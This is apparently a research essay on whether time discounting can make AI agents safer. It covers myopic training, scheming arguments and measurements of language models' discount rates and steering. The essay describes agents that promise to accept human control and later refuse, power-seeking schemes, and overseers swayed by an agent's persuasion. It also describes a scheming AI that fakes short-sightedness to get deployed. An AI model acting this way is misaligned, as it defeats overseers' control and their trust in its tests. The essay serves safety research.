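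An agent with the human curve may also promise to accept human control and then change its mind. Suppose it loses 10 units of reward on the day it hands over a task and earns 12 units for complying thirty days later. A hundred days before the handover, it values the loss at 4.35 and the later reward at 4.46, so it honestly says it will comply. On the day, it values them at 10 and 8.63, so it refuses. It changes its mind about 73 days before the handover, so overseers would have to ask again close to the time or give the reward for compliance immediately.

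### Usefulness lost and safety gained

A discount function applies to honest projects as well as harmful ones. Suppose an agent can spend 1 unit today on a research project that returns 3 units in a year, or on a scheme to gain power that returns 100 units in ten years. The table shows whether the agent would accept each, considered separately.

| Discounting | Research project | Scheme for gaining power |
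|---|---|---|
| None | accepts | accepts |
| Human curve, k = 0.013 | refuses | accepts |
| Exponential, same half-value delay | refuses | refuses |
| Hard horizon of 400 days | accepts | refuses |

The human curve gives the worst result in both columns. The agent that uses it rejects an investment that triples within a year, which would please most companies, because it needs a return of 5.7 times the amount invested. It still accepts the scheme because a return of 100 is well above the threshold of 48. The exponential agent is no more useful in this example, but it is safer. The agent with the hard horizon does what a designer would want in both cases, although it would ignore any harm after day 400 and might postpone some tasks endlessly.

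We made up these returns, and the ranking depends on them. If the scheme returned only 20 times what the agent put in, the agent with the human curve would refuse it too. But we expect the most dangerous schemes to have the largest returns, while many useful projects bring modest gains after months or years.

Overseers could recover some of the lost usefulness by giving the agent extra reward today for starting good long-term projects. An immediate bonus of 0.5 units would be enough for the research project, since the agent values its return of 3 units at about 0.52. This resembles MONA, in which the overseer's approval supplies the foresight that the agent lacks. But if overseers have to judge long-term projects, a designer could give the agent a much shorter horizon than the human curve provides.

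Without such bonuses, a developer who wanted the agent to accept the research project would have to lower k to just under 0.0055. The threshold for a ten-year scheme would then fall from 48 to about 21.

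## Do trained systems have the time preference their designers intended?

The thresholds calculated so far assume that an agent discounts at the rate its designer chose. That assumption holds for a planning program that multiplies each simulated reward by D(t), but it may not hold for a trained neural network. In training, γ only sets how much credit an action gets for later rewards, and many different preferences could produce the same behaviour.

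The link is weaker still for language models, because any discount factor in training applies to steps of text or steps of a task, not to the days and years in the situations the model reads about. One training episode might be a single reply, written in seconds, that sets out a ten-year plan for a company. In his report on scheming (an AI faking good behaviour during training to gain power later), Carlsmith argues that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes "beyond-episode" goals more likely. These goals concern what happens after the episode ends and would supply the motive for scheming. He expects this effect from long episodes and also from short ones designed to encourage long-term planning, so short episodes don't guarantee a short-sighted system.

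### Short-sighted training and far-sighted thinking

Critics of myopic training argued in 2020 that it does little to prevent long-term planning. Suppose an overseer gives each action a mark M, and training counts only the mark for the current action. The critics showed that ordinary, far-sighted training would favour the same behaviour if it used the reward

R = M(this action) − γ × M(best action in the next state).

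For example, an agent might lay foundations now and build a house at the next step. The overseer marks the house at 10 and the foundations at 9, because foundations make the house possible. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the equivalent rewards are 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the foundations and 10 for the house. A far-sighted agent with these rewards values laying foundations at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as the overseer's mark. A network that plans ahead will therefore do well whether it is trained myopically on the marks or far-sightedly on the rewards. Myopic training may even require it to plan ahead, since it can't predict the 9 without working out what foundations are for.

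The critics also thought that myopic training makes the overseer's job much harder. If an agent sends an email, the overseer has to score it before anyone has replied. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the reply and let the algorithm assign credit to the email.

The critics also doubted supporters' hope that an overseer who judges actions in advance will be harder to manipulate. To train an agent to build a rocket, the overseer would have to predict which nuts and bolts the rocket will need months later. Predictions that detailed would probably also include any persuasive material the agent was planning to show the overseer, who could be swayed by it in advance.

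One reply was that mistakes in rating actions do less damage than mistakes in rewarding outcomes. In one case, an AI trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles instead of finishing the race. A person rating each action would not have approved of the circling. The critics answered that a person watching that closely could also have corrected the reward. This part of the dispute depends on whether people judge actions better than outcomes, which probably varies from task to task.

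Another reply was that the existence of an equivalent far-sighted reward function doesn't show that the trained agent will be dangerous. Even random marks correspond to some such function, but nobody expects random marks to produce an agent that seeks power. Others suggested training the agent to copy what the overseer would do, so that nobody scores its actions by their consequences. The critics accepted that this might avoid the problem but doubted that it could compete with other methods.

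The two sides largely agreed that myopic training is not particularly likely to produce myopic thinking. Many defenders of myopic training valued it for the incentives it removes. The same caveat applies to MONA.

### Does capable thinking bring long-term goals with it?

A more pessimistic argument, from a forum discussion, is that nearly any very capable system will end up with long-term goals. On this view, myopic and far-sighted agents would think about rocks the same way, because the facts about rocks are the same for both. The skills for bringing about distant events are similarly general, and nobody knows how to separate the ability to think about the distant future from caring about it. If we searched possible programs for ones that think well about the long term, the first thousand we found would also care about it.

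The main reply rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. An intelligent machine could always prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute. The pessimist agrees that this is possible but thinks training is very unlikely to produce such a machine. An agent that truly cared only about the present would have no use for power later, so making one must be at least as hard as removing the desire for power directly.

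No one has counted the programs, so the claim about the first thousand is a guess. It also seems to assume that the search selects for long-term thinking, while a developer of a short-sighted system could select for good performance on short tasks. But many of the tasks developers want AI to do are long, and the argument is stronger for those.

A third participant suggested that a rational agent's discount rate should match actual conditions, such as how fast paperclips decay or the real interest rate. If training pushes systems towards such a rate, a system designed with the human discount curve may not keep it.

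### What language models choose when offered money

Several groups have tried to measure time preference in language models by asking them to choose between sums of money. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used 217 choices, ran each 100 times per model and fitted the hyperbolic curve to the answers. Every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do.

In February 2025, other researchers tested whether the models' discount curves were closer to an exponential or a hyperbola. They offered models $1,000 now or some multiple of it after n months, and estimated the later sum that each model would choose half the time. If that sum is $2,000 for a one-year delay, the model gives a reward a year away a weight of 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. A hyperbola closely fitted the weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and an exponential fitted them poorly. Larger models were generally closer to a hyperbola than smaller ones.

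The researchers concluded that large models give considerable weight to the future. A hyperbolic shape alone doesn't establish this, because a hyperbola with a high k can still fall steeply. The researchers also excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve from the main analysis. Larger models may simply be better at reproducing the human pattern from their training text, which would be the unintentional import described at the start. The models made all their choices from the same "now", so a hyperbolic fit doesn't show that they would reverse their preferences as a reward came closer.

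Rios-Sialer and colleagues (June 2026) used Kirby's questionnaire and found that language models had discount rates below 0.005 per day, about a third to an eighth of the human controls' rate of 0.013. At those rates, a reward loses half its value in about 230 to 615 days, compared with 77 for the controls. If the curve held for ten years, a scheme would have to return only about 7 to 17 times what was put into it to be attractive, compared with 48 times at the human rate. A designer who relied on a language model to pick up human impatience from its training text would get much less protection than expected.

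Reasoning in writing before answering also changed the models' measured time preference, making a model with 4 billion parameters more biased towards the present and one with 8 billion more patient. It is hard to say whether the answers with or without written reasoning reveal a model's "real" time preference.

### When the premium falls as the wait grows

A single value for k can hide answers that make no sense as discounting. A hyperbolic discounter's break-even premium is k times the delay, so it rises linearly with the delay.

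Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for a pattern of this kind. They modelled the chance that a language model would choose the later payment as

σ(b₀ + b_d × delay + b_p × premium),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For an ordinary discounter, b_d is negative and b_p is positive. The premium needed for a 50% chance of waiting then rises with the delay, by −b_d/b_p per day.

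Most of the models tested did not show the expected pattern. The clearest exception was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, although it discounted only weakly over short delays. The smaller Qwen3-4B required less extra money for longer waits. Tak and colleagues had found that models which reason before answering follow the basic rules of rational choice more closely, but several of these models still failed to trade money against time sensibly.

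### Choosing money that can't arrive in time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran a simpler test of whether models respect a deadline. Their 960 prompts offered a choice between an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and one that paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the first investment could pay out in time, so any agent that cared about the deadline should have chosen it, however patient the agent was.

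Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year investment in 47% to 53% of these cases, but not because it was undecided. Its answers depended strongly on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the later reward. When the prompt gave no deadline, swapping the order didn't change its preference.

Of 29 other models given the same test, only leading commercial ones chose the investment that could pay out in time, doing so in 95% to 100% of cases. These included GPT-5.4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude models. The smaller Claude models seemed to use a simple two-way rule that stopped working at longer horizons.

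A model that ignores the dates and picks the larger sum will look very patient. An experimenter who asked only about money, without deadlines, could therefore record a low discount rate for a model that hadn't weighed the delay.

### Telling a model to be patient

A designer who dislikes a model's time preference could try changing it with a prompt. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model where on the list it would first switch to the later payment. They converted the answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, then compared the results from prompts telling the model to be "future-oriented" with those from prompts telling it to be "present-oriented".

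Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to the largest possible difference of 0.33. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more rather than less when told to think of the future. They may have misunderstood the question, since a patient model gives a low number on this scale.

The two models that followed the instruction also responded to roles. They chose the later payment when told to act as a finance minister and became less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. When told to act as an AI, they were future-oriented. None of the 12 models changed its answers based on whether the prompt placed it in Iran, the United States or Europe.

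A time preference that one sentence in the prompt can change is convenient for a designer but weak as a safety measure. A customer who told the model to act as a finance minister could make it more patient without realising that its impatience was meant to keep it safe.

### Why the measurements disagree

The tests differed in almost every respect, as the table shows.

| Test | Sums | Delays | Main result |
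|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM economicus?* | $0 to $1,000 | 1 month to 50 years | all models discount more steeply than people |
| GPT-4o and others, February 2025 | $1,000 now, $500 to $30,000 later | 1 to 60 months | hyperbola fits GPT-4o and larger models well |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | about 20 cents | up to 4 weeks | 2 of 12 models respond strongly to instructions |
| Tak and colleagues | $6 to $85 | 7 to 180 days | most models lack the expected pattern |
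| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | under $100 | 7 to 186 days | k below 0.005 per day |

The range of delays could account for some of the disagreement about whether models are more patient than people. The median answers in Thaler's experiment imply a human k of about 0.011 per day for a one-month delay but only 0.0016 for ten years. A model with a constant k of 0.004 would therefore seem more patient than people over a month and less patient over a decade. The models also changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026, so the two results could differ even if the questions were identical.

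The wording and format of the question also affect the results. GPT-4o's choices between two sums fit a hyperbolic discount curve almost perfectly, but Mazyaki and colleagues found that its answers to the same question varied widely when it had to name a switching point. The two experiments may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but its ability to handle the question seems a likelier explanation than a change in its time preference.

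The fitting method can also create an apparent preference. A questionnaire assigns a discount rate k to almost any set of answers, so a model that always picks the second option will seem extremely patient if the later payment is always listed second. Tak and colleagues found a relationship in the wrong direction, using a method that could detect one. The February 2025 study excluded inconsistent models from its main analysis, so its curves look more orderly than language models generally are.

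To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to give the same models the same choices in several formats, with the order of the options reversed and with delays from days to decades.

### Changing the preference inside the network

A more direct approach is to change the numbers inside the network while it runs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B that affect its choices over time. In one method, they copied internal activity from a run with one time horizon into a run with another and checked whether the answer changed. The methods pointed mainly to the second half of the network, especially a layer 24 attention component, which moves information between parts of the text.

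Information about time was easiest to read a little later, at layer 26, where a simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term cases with 99.2% accuracy. The network arranged time horizons in order from seconds to centuries, then reduced them to a choice between short and long just before it began its reply.

To steer the model, the researchers added a fixed pattern of activity associated with long-term choices, multiplied by a strength setting. This worked best in layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26, where the preference was easiest to read. At layer 22, a strength of 50 multiplied the odds of the long-term answer by about 3.4 and raised the researchers' score from 0.17 to 1.39. If that score is the logarithm of the odds, the chance of a long-term answer rose from about 54% to 80%.

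Steering also changed longer pieces of writing, which were about dealing with urgent problems at a negative setting and about strategy at a positive one. But the writing got worse at a strength of 60 in either direction, and the best setting was close to that strength.

This control also has no units, so a designer can push the model towards "short" or "long" but can't set k to 0.013 per day without measuring the model's choices again, with the problems described above. Steering may not repair faulty reasoning about time either. If the model ignores a one-year deadline, pushing it towards long-term answers could make it choose the ten-year investment even more often.

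Designers could also retrain a model on the preferences they want it to have. The February 2025 researchers tried this with political preferences, using the views of a simulated citizens' assembly, and reduced the model's political bias. A designer could similarly retrain a model on answers generated from a human discount curve. The model would then probably follow that curve when answering similar questions, but it might not apply it to its own work.

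### Do answers about money predict what an agent will do?

The models in these experiments received no money and did not have to wait. A model can answer that it would take $55 in 117 days because this matches prudent advice, even if it has no tendency to make sacrifices for later gains in its own tasks.

There is some evidence that preferences measured by multiple-choice questions carry over to open-ended answers. In the February 2025 study, researchers asked models questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance if there are several options, but each test was still a single written answer. People also show more present bias about work than about money, so even a good measurement of time preference for money may not apply to effort.

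Unlike a model answering a questionnaire, an agent working for hours sees the results of its earlier actions, may run short of time and can receive new instructions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list multi-turn conversations and agent tasks among the settings that still need study, because a model's representation of time could change during them.

An experimenter could test this directly by giving an agent a long programming job, letting it spend the first hour building a tool that speeds up the rest, and varying how long the tool takes to save back that hour. At k = 0.005 per day, a benefit that arrives ten hours later loses only about 0.2% of its value, so an agent that discounted its work as it discounts money should build any tool that saves clearly more time than it takes to build. If the agent regularly refused, it would be acting less patiently than its answers about money implied.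 The experimenter would still have to check that the agent understood how much time the tool would save, since it might also refuse because it underestimated the savings.

The same experiment could look for preference reversals. Researchers would ask the agent at the start whether it planned to stop and test its code halfway through, then see whether it did. If it planned to test but skipped the test without having learned anything new, this would be much better evidence of dynamic inconsistency than a hyperbola fitted to choices between hypothetical payments.

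Even this test might not detect the long-term goals that matter most for safety. A scheming AI would have reason to appear short-sighted if it knew that its developers would deploy only short-sighted systems. It could turn down the $55 and skip the useful tool while waiting for a much larger reward after deployment.
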